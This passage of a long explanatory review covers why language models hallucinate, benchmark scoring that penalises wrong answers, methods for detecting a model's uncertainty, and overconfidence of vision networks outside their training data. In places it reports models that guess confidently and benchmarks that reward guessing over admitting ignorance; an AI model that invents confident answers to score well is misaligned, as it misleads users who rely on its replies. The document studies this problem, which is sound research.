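| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It had a lower score when the scoring rule was unstated because it was willing to abstain, not because it knew less.

The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. When the prompt didn't state the scoring, the model answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. This figure is approximate because the two results come from separate runs.

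Neither model was reliable on these questions. In OpenAI's figures, the newer model answered 48% of them (its coverage) and got 54% of those answers wrong (its selective risk). The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can have a threefold difference in error rate. It can't show that a change in scoring caused the difference, because the two models differ in many ways besides how often they abstain.

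### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to take points off for errors. The benchmark sets a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and scores each reply as follows: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore gains by answering exactly when its confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

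When t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version mistakenly gives 2). A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know", while a model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer. If the benchmark counted only right answers, both models should answer.

This is Chow's 1970 rule on a different scale, with a threshold of 0.75 corresponding to a rejection penalty of 0.25. Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. Many exams for people have deducted points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

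The penalty itself is old, but Kalai and colleagues add that benchmarks should state it in the question, which they call an open rubric. They also propose that popular benchmarks adopt the penalty instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests. A model can do badly on a specialised test and still lead the rankings that developers care about. The 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

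The case for stating the penalty for wrong answers is that no single penalty suits every question. Inventing a weight limit for a lift could do far more harm than inventing the expansion of an acronym. If a benchmark keeps its penalty secret, a model must guess how cautious to be, and the benchmark's designers must defend their choice of number. If the question states the penalty, even an arbitrary number gives a fair test of whether the model can adjust its caution.

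Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics have a weakness, since few users say how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model might learn to abstain properly when the prompt contains a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. A benchmark with unstated penalties that reflected real harms could test whether a model judges the stakes for itself, though someone would have to quantify those harms.

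### Rewarding a developer for caution

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring method would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answers a question twice and checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". They applied this to four models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

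| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

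The safeguard reduced errors for every model, but it also lowered accuracy, by 13 points for Grok 4, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who wanted to climb an accuracy ranking would therefore leave it out. But when scoring included a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score.

The second column complicates the case for open rubrics. The prompt there didn't mention a penalty, yet the safeguard still improved scores, and for three of the four models it improved them more than when the rule was stated. A hidden penalty is therefore enough to encourage this kind of caution. The advantage of stating the rule is that the same model can also do well when there is no penalty, as in the third column. But the prompt in that column told the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead. The small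 gains in accuracy came from this choice, not from abstention.

### Whether a system that can abstain must hallucinate

The pretraining theorem does not imply that language models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they will. Kalai and colleagues reject that conclusion. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

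The bound allows for such a system through δ. If the model in the unknown birthday example always replies "I don't know", while the source text always gives a date, the judge's misclassification rate is still 50%, which on its own would imply an error rate near 100%. But the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the source, so δ is 1. The bound becomes 1 − 0.005 − 1, which is below zero, so it is compatible with no errors.

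A model can avoid giving false birthdays if it stops imitating the frequencies of its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved model should be poorly calibrated in their special sense, though it can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the people who wrote them were describing gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's.

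Other assumptions limit the theorem further. The result on facts seen once assumes that each fact is random, unrelated to the others and expressible in only one way. The framework treats a biography with one false date and one that is false throughout as equal errors. It also does not account for hedges, or for questions that are ambiguous because the model lacks context. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. One common alternative definition covers any statement without a basis in the training data. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound holds for that definition too, because they assume the training data are true, so a false statement cannot have a basis in them.

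Some of the assumptions may be stronger than necessary. *Innovation* (2026) looks for the weakest condition under which an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala (2024), implies hallucination, and identifies a single condition, which it calls innovation. Researchers can measure innovation directly, whereas they must estimate calibration and the share of unseen facts indirectly. The earlier version did not allow for abstention, so the new result does not show that hallucination is unavoidable for a system that can decline to answer.

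However, abstaining limits the range of what a model can produce. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full variety of valid output. The database with a calculator avoids errors by answering only a very narrow range of questions, so few people would want it as a general assistant.

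### Would different scoring change the models?

The theorem concerns pretraining, so it doesn't show whether benchmarks cause hallucination to persist afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, and that benchmarks that reward guessing therefore lead to models that guess. This is plausible, but they did not compare a model trained under accuracy scoring with one trained under penalties. Their experiment with the safeguard shows which choice would raise a developer's score. Separate experiments address whether rewards of this kind can train a model to be calibrated.

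Some evidence suggests that benchmarks are not the main obstacle to reducing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and most benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining during that time. OpenAI released a model that declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions, even though this lowered its accuracy. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, such as keeping their customers, so benchmark scoring probably slows progress more than it prevents it.

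*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct rebuttal of OpenAI's account, argues that hallucination follows from the architecture of language models, which learn patterns in text and have no access to the world those texts describe. On this view, a model cannot detect that it lacks a basis for an answer, so it is not choosing to guess. Changing the rewards by rescoring benchmarks could therefore alter only its surface behaviour, not the cause of hallucination.

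The argument from incentives does not require a model to intend to guess, because guessing will spread if developers keep the versions that score best and those are the versions that guess. The claim that models cannot tell when they have no basis for an answer is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's results. About 43% of its answers were right where it chose to answer, but only about 9% were right where it had to be told to, so something in the model was tracking the difference between the two groups of questions. But the rebuttal is right that better incentives cannot supply a signal that a model lacks. GPT-5-mini was still wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, and a penalty for wrong answers can reduce those errors only as far as the model can tell them apart from its right answers.

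A few developers may already be changing how they score models. Kalai and colleagues point to a "net score" in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. They consider this better than plain accuracy, though not suitable for every use, and suggest adding the rule to the prompt. A figure in one company's report is still much less than they propose, which is to change the main public leaderboards.

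If those leaderboards adopted a heavy penalty now, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question could rank above the models. The four models in the safeguard experiment mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, while the program would have scored zero.

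## The view that models already hold a usable sense of what they know

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Many researchers think that language models already have some way of doing this. On this view, a model that invents a birthday contains information that the date is doubtful, but the reply leaves it out. Developers would only have to find this information and pass it on to the user, rather than teach the model where its knowledge ends.

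Here, a model "knows what it knows" if something measurable, either inside it or in its repeated answers, differs between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. This does not require the model to be aware of anything. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, borrow a distinction from psychology between monitoring, which means assessing what one knows, and control, which means acting on that assessment. In these terms, the claim is that models monitor fairly well but fail at control.

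### Judging an answer and predicting one

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested two ways of getting a model to assess itself. They used models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Those models are long out of date, and most had only been pretrained.

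In one method, the researchers showed the model a question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gave to "(A)" is called P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but adding twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

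Steyvers and colleagues used much the same method on GPT-4o mini. The resulting probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than people could by reading the model's explanations. As the view describes, some of the model's information about its own accuracy did not reach those readers.

The other method estimates P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before any answer is proposed. P(IK) is specific to one model, since models trained on different text will answer different questions correctly, whereas P(True) concerns a claim about the world, so a model can apply it to an answer that somebody else wrote.

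Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models to produce P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. A model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then trained the whole model, along with a small added output, to predict these labels. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86, though it did worse on most other kinds of tasks.

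Information in the prompt also affected the score. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

Post-training seems to distort these signals without wiping them out. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model post-trained with human ratings and found that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were badly calibrated. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three sets of questions. The researchers warned that heavier post-training might do damage that temperature scaling cannot undo. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the confidence of newer open models still separated right answers from wrong ones well, which offers some reassurance.

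P(IK) might, however, measure only how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection and tested it with two models of the same design, A and B, pretrained on different text. They compared the models' scores on trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 41% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on its own 826 questions and 41% on A's 650. P(IK) was therefore partly specific to the model, but each model's average differed by only about six points between the two sets.

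### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that guesses will often guess differently the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this observation into a measure. The model answers the same question several times, ten in their main experiments. A second language model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is a number for how widely the answers spread over the groups:

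semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p × ln p

Here p is the share of the answers that fall in a group, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that eight of ten answers give 3 July as a birthday, one gives 15 June and one gives 1 January. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so

semantic entropy = −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.64

If the ten answers give ten different dates, each share is 0.1 and the entropy is −10 × (0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. If all ten give the same date, the entropy is zero.

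Sorting by meaning is the important step because the eight answers that agree might all be worded differently ("3 July", "July 3rd", "He was born on the third of July"). A measure that compared exact words would then count ten different answers and give 2.30 in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and simple maths problems, using models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True) averaged 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored about the same. The method sometimes grouped replies incorrectly. When a model gave "1 October 1998" in some replies and "1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

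Agreement between answers is still informative in much newer models. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, a two-answer version of the same idea, reduced errors in every model they tried. Semantic entropy as calculated above needs only the text of the replies, so it also works with commercial chatbots. Its main drawback is the computation needed to answer every question many times, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce with a more efficient statistical estimate.

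Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently. If the training text contained a false birthday, the model may give that date ten times out of ten. Its semantic entropy is then zero, just as it would be if the date were correct. Asking a hundred times would not help, because the calculation measures how much the model's answers vary and doesn't check them against the facts. Similarly, a driving system that chose the same dry-road speed every time it processed a wet road would show no uncertainty by this measure.

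Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, by which they mean wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and common misconceptions learned from the training data. They measured their AUROC of 0.79 on errors of every kind, so they infer that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in the models they tested.

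### Probes on a model's activations

Researchers can also look for the signal inside the model during a single run. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input and leaves the model unchanged. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) connected the two approaches by training probes to estimate semantic entropy from activations instead of from repeated answers.

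Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built one of the simplest probes in *No Answer Needed*. They gave a model a trivia question and recorded one layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Then they let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. After thousands of questions, they subtracted the average of the activations that came before wrong answers from the average of those that came before right answers. The result is a direction in activation space. They scored each new question by how far its activations lie along this direction, and a high score predicts a right answer.

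The researchers tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared the probe with each model's stated confidence and with classifiers given only the text of the question. On new trivia questions, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe. But when the researchers moved to other kinds of fact without retraining, the probe beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 points of AUROC (one point is 0.01) on the birth years of notable people, and by 5 to 18 points on which country a city is in. About 160 labelled questions were enough for a robust result. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know" without being told that they could, and these replies were associated with low probe scores.

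The same probe did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. One plausible reason is that success on such a problem depends on steps the model has not yet taken when it reaches the end of the question. Cencerrado and colleagues included a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but prompted it in the same way as the others, so we can learn little from their results about models that work through a problem at length.

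*What Am I Missing?* (2026) had models ask a teacher model questions while solving maths problems. A probe on the model's activations before and after it asked its question gave reasonably calibrated predictions of whether its final answer would be right. The signal in the question itself was visible before the teacher replied.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations in a looped model, which passes the text through the same layers several times, could predict which responses would be correct. The test used 412 responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.52 for simple features of the visible text. Only 45 of the responses were wrong, so these figures are imprecise.

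*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to read the correct result of a sum from a model's activations, and the probes often succeeded even when the model's output was wrong. A likely explanation is that the model had partial, noisy information about the result and failed to turn it into the right output. If the probes had instead read the two numbers and added them, they should have recovered the result as accurately as they recovered the numbers, and they did not.

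*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar result from two probes, one trained to identify the correct option and the other to identify the option the model would choose. Both options could be read from the model's activations, and they often differed. This is the most direct support for the idea that models have knowledge that doesn't reach their answers, but it does not show that the model could tell which of the two signals to trust.

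### Knowledge or difficulty

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting self-knowledge. Questions about minor footballers of the 1930s are hard for every language model, so a probe that had learned to recognise such topics would score well. One test is to try predicting the errors from another model's activations. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own do, the probe is probably detecting how hard the questions are.

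Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *Masked by Consensus*. On full sets of maths questions, probes on a model's own activations did no better than probes on another model's. On factual questions, the same was true for two of the three models. The researchers suspected that this comparison hid a difference between the probes, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. When two models mostly get the same questions right and wrong, a signal of what one model knows also predicts what the other knows.

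They therefore kept the same probes but looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, and it appeared for every pair of models. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onward, which fits the idea that the model is retrieving a memory. Maths questions still showed no advantage. All the probes were much less accurate when limited to questions on which the two models differed, so the signal specific to each model is real but small.

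*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion with larger models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on exam-style questions. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model and might have spotted the errors by knowing the right answers, so the researchers repeated the test with the answers hidden. They again found little sign that a model has special information about itself.

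The study of the looped model found evidence for and against this view. A classifier given only features of the question predicted which questions the model would get right about as well as the model's activations did. But when the model answered the same question twice, the activations still helped tell the better answer from the worse one. Difficulty and topic cannot explain this, because the question was the same.

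For a user who wants a warning, it may not matter whether the signal comes from the model's self-knowledge or the question's difficulty. An obscure researcher's birthday is hard for nearly every model, so a probe that detects only obscurity would still flag the answer. The distinction matters when a model lacks a fact that most models know, or gets a question wrong that looks easy, because a measure of difficulty would give no warning.

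### How a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that makes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, decline to answer. They built an approximate copy of the model that is easier to interpret because its basic units, called features, are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features strengthen or weaken others, then changed those features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

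The main example is an unknown man called Michael Batkin. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", which is a reasonable guess for a system that predicts text. Asked as a chat assistant which sport he plays, it replied with an apology and no answer. The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a person asks the assistant a question and become more active when the name is unfamiliar.

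A familiar name makes these features less active. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, so the model replied "Basketball". The researchers could make the model hallucinate by activating the "known answer" features when the question was about Batkin. The model then named a sport, apparently at random, though Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that it quite consistently chose chess.

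The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Once the model had begun to answer, it gave a plausible title from Karpathy's field. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined instead. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

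This mechanism only partly fits the view. Claude 3.5 Haiku used an internal signal to decide whether to answer, and the signal worked for Batkin, Jordan and Batson. With Karpathy, however, the signal itself was wrong, because it responded to a familiar name when the question was about a fact. A model may be most likely to invent a confident answer when asked about a well-known person on something other than what they are known for.

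The evidence comes from a handful of prompts and one model. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Some interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests the researchers found only part of the mechanism. However, they note that Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown names with a different method.

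Models also differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. Şenol and colleagues gave 14 models 3,000 questions about invented people and things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. Scores that combined admitting limits with calibration ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models were good at finding information that a document did contain. Models that showed more restraint were not reliably better calibrated. This is consistent with monitoring and control being separate, but the researchers measured only behaviour, with reasoning switched off, and do not claim that the low-scoring models had a signal they failed to use.

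### Errors that look like knowledge

The most serious objection is that none of the methods above can distinguish some errors from correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals track whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. It divides hallucinations into two groups. Some have little to do with what the model has learned about the subject and are fairly easy to detect, as when it picks a sport for Michael Batkin. Others come from a strong but misleading association, as when it names the city where a scientist worked as her birthplace. For this second group, detection methods based on LLaMA's internal states had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

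*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found high certainty in 10% to 40% of hallucinations on questions whose answers the model demonstrably had. *HACK* (2025) put the share at 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Both also found that, at every threshold they used, correct answers were more often highly certain than hallucinations were. Certainty is therefore informative on average, but a user who relied on it would still accept many errors.

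Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked whether confident errors are more fragile than confident correct answers, in which case a small disturbance might expose them. The alternative is stable miscalibration, in which the model returns to much the same internal state after a disturbance and makes the same mistake. Stability would then not show that an answer is correct.

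Okutomi asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as sport, geography and disease statistics, and had it state its confidence in each answer. It got 36.1% of the questions wrong, including 21.1% of all questions where it stated a confidence of at least 80%. Okutomi then gave 40 of these confident errors and 40 confident correct answers to three small open-weight models, one of them a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, added slight random noise to the input, and measured how far the activations moved. They moved almost equally for both groups, and the small differences could be due to chance.

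The experiment is weaker than its conclusion suggests. GPT-4.1 mini made the confident errors, but Okutomi measured fragility in other models, which may have known the answers. He also wrote the questions, without independent checks. The result counts against the idea that a little noise will reliably expose confident errors, but it doesn't show how stable those errors are inside the model that made them.

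Okutomi's other results allow a rough estimate of how usable the signal was. When the prompt allowed GPT-4.1 mini to abstain, it answered 42.7% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 36.1% to about 11% of all questions, compared with about 15% if it had abstained on the same number at random. Its right answers fell from 63.9% to 31.8%. The model had some ability to identify its own errors, but it also lost half of its right answers, and about a quarter of the answers it still gave were wrong.

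## The view that a system cannot see where its training ends

Researchers can detect a model's uncertainty from its internal workings only if training produced a signal there that tracks the model's errors. On this view, training produces no such signal for inputs unlike the training data, because the system learns to distinguish the cases in its data but not to recognize where the data end. Its confidence on unfamiliar inputs is an extrapolation, which may be high or low for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

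### A dry-weather network in the rain

Suppose the driving system trained without rain contains a network that sorts each patch of the scene ahead into "clear road", "vehicle" or "person". The network turns pixels into features, which are internal numbers that respond to patterns such as edges or wheels, and uses them to score each category. Then it rains, and one patch is a sheet of water reflecting the sky.

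The network has to divide a total probability of 100% among the categories it was trained on, whatever the picture shows. Scores of 3 for "clear road", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "person" become probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, after rounding. The network could avoid overconfidence by giving each category about 33%, but training never rewarded it for doing that with pictures of water. Object detectors, which find and label objects in an image, can give every category a low score. The car may then treat the spot as empty, which is dangerous if heavy rain caused a pedestrian to get low scores.

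A correct label can also mislead. In the training data, every road labelled "clear" had good grip. On a slippery road, the network may correctly output "clear road" because nothing is in the way, even though the car is going too fast to stop.

The network may also lack the features that would reveal rain as new. Training strengthens features that help to separate the categories in the training images. All the roads in those images are dry, so a feature that detected a wet sheen would never have improved an answer. Dry and wet asphalt may then produce nearly the same features, and therefore nearly the same confidence. A network might learn a feature for shiny surfaces because it helps to recognise cars, and that feature might also respond to a wet road, but nobody could rely on this.

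Finally, confidence can grow as inputs move away from the data. Take a simpler network with two categories, "clear road" and "obstacle", and a single score s that is positive when the network favours "clear road". Its confidence in "clear road" is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the score is twice the value of a feature that measures how smooth the surface looks. The smoothest dry road in the training data has a value of 1, so its score is 2 and the confidence is about 88%. Standing water looks far smoother, so its value might be 5, which gives a score of 10 and a confidence of about 99.995%. No training example had a value above 1, so no evidence supports the extra confidence, which comes from extending a straight line past the last data point.

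A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, an extra category for unfamiliar scenes does not help if wet and dry roads produce the same features.

### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the straight-line growth in the example is a general property of ReLU networks, a very common kind. Their units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. As long as the same units output zero, the scores are a linear function of the input. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the scores follow straight lines within each one.

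Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. The line cannot return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, and there are only finitely many of them, so it eventually enters a region and stays there. From that point, the score of each category changes at a constant rate. The lead of the category with the highest rate grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that category approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two categories have identical coefficients in a region. Identical coefficients would be very unusual in a normally trained network.

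Temperature scaling cannot prevent this. A temperature of 5 would bring the score for standing water back from 10 to 2, and the confidence back to 88%. But an input five times as far out has a score of 50, which the same temperature reduces only to 10, so the confidence is again 99.995%. Abstaining when confidence is below a threshold does not help either, because inputs far enough out pass any threshold short of 100%.

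Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. A photograph taken in rain therefore cannot be as far from the training data as the theorem requires. Fog has almost the reverse effect of the scaling used in the proof. In the standard physical model, it replaces part of the light from each object with a uniform grey, which reduces contrast and moves the pixels towards the middle of their range. The theorem shows that these networks have no built-in tendency to become less confident outside their training data, but it does not predict how confident a particular network will be in heavy rain.

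Experiments by Hein and colleagues suggest that networks can also be overconfident on images with valid pixel values. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs of the same kind and still 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. The researchers also multiplied the pixel values of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut them back to the valid range. The network's confidence was still above 95% on nearly all the resulting images.

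### Tests with distorted images and bad weather

A calibration temperature fitted on data from dry roads may not suit wet ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested for this kind of failure on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method the researchers used to estimate uncertainty.

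Temperature scaling cut the median calibration error on distorted CIFAR-10 images from 12.7 points to 4.9, but the error was still 18 points or more in a quarter of the distorted test sets. When the task was to predict clicks on advertisements, and the researchers scrambled part of the data to simulate change over time, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction. Good calibration on familiar data was therefore a poor predictor of calibration after the data shifted.

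These classifiers are now old, and none of them was used for driving. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) studied a case much closer to the rain example in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them on fog, rain, snow and night without further training. The standard detection score, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell by as much as 62.9% at night. The least robust detector, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions.

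How well confidence matched accuracy depended on the detector's design. The YOLO detectors, which find and label objects in a single step, had the lowest calibration errors. But calibration error doesn't show whether the other detectors were overconfident or underconfident.

The test is limited as a measure of safety in two ways. The clear images and the bad-weather images come from different collections, so different cameras and streets may explain part of the decline. Calibration error also covers only the objects a detector reports. A pedestrian it misses has no confidence value, so a detector can be well calibrated in rain and still overlook people.

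In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) measured the accuracy and confidence of five small vision-language models at different levels of fog. These models answer questions about images in words. The test set had 1,000 everyday photographs, though two of the models were given only the first 600 or 400. A red box marked one object in each photograph, and the models chose its name from four options. The researchers added simulated fog in eight steps, reducing visibility from 250 metres to about 2 metres.

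Accuracy had fallen halfway to chance when visibility was 12 to 16 metres. At 2 metres the models were guessing and got about 25% of answers right, but the four that had been confident on clear images still had average internal confidence of 68% to 84% and stated confidence of 61% to 100%. For these four, visibility had to drop to a sixth or less of the distance at which accuracy fell halfway before confidence fell halfway too. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, and its internal confidence followed its accuracy.

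The same models gave a better signal when Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". As the fog thickened, the models started to choose it slightly before their accuracy had fallen halfway. So they contained information about the fog, although it barely affected their confidence in the four names. This is evidence against the claim that a system can never see where its training ends, but these models' training had probably included foggy photographs, whereas the driving network had been trained without any rain.

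Fauzan and Surya also found that a standard test covers only a limited range of fog. The simulated fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of distortions that Ovadia and colleagues also drew on, corresponds to a visibility of 55 to 110 metres across its full range of strengths. At those visibilities, the five models' accuracy stayed within five points of its clear-image level. An engineer who tested them only on ImageNet-C would conclude that fog was not a problem.

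### Networks that disagree

One reply is that a single network may be unable to detect where its training ends, but several networks can reveal it by disagreeing. An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Training on images of dry roads leads them to the same answers on dry roads but doesn't make them agree about water. If five networks give "clear road" probabilities of 95%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 30%, the average is 63%, which is a much better warning than the first network's 95%.

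Bayesian neural networks apply the same idea within one network. They learn a range of plausible values for each parameter, rather than a single value, and average the answers over that range. Dropout approximates this with less computation by switching off random units, running the network many times and averaging the results. Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods on distorted ImageNet photographs. The last column of the table shows the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets matched or exceeded.

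| Method | Median calibration error | Upper-quartile calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Dropout | 4.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Dropout, last layer only | 7.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Bayesian, last layer only | 10.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Limiting the uncertainty to the last layer lost much of the benefit of dropout. This fits the problem of missing features, because the last layer can use only the features that earlier layers pass on. The experiment did not test that explanation, however. A fully Bayesian network did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found this approach hard to get working on larger tasks.

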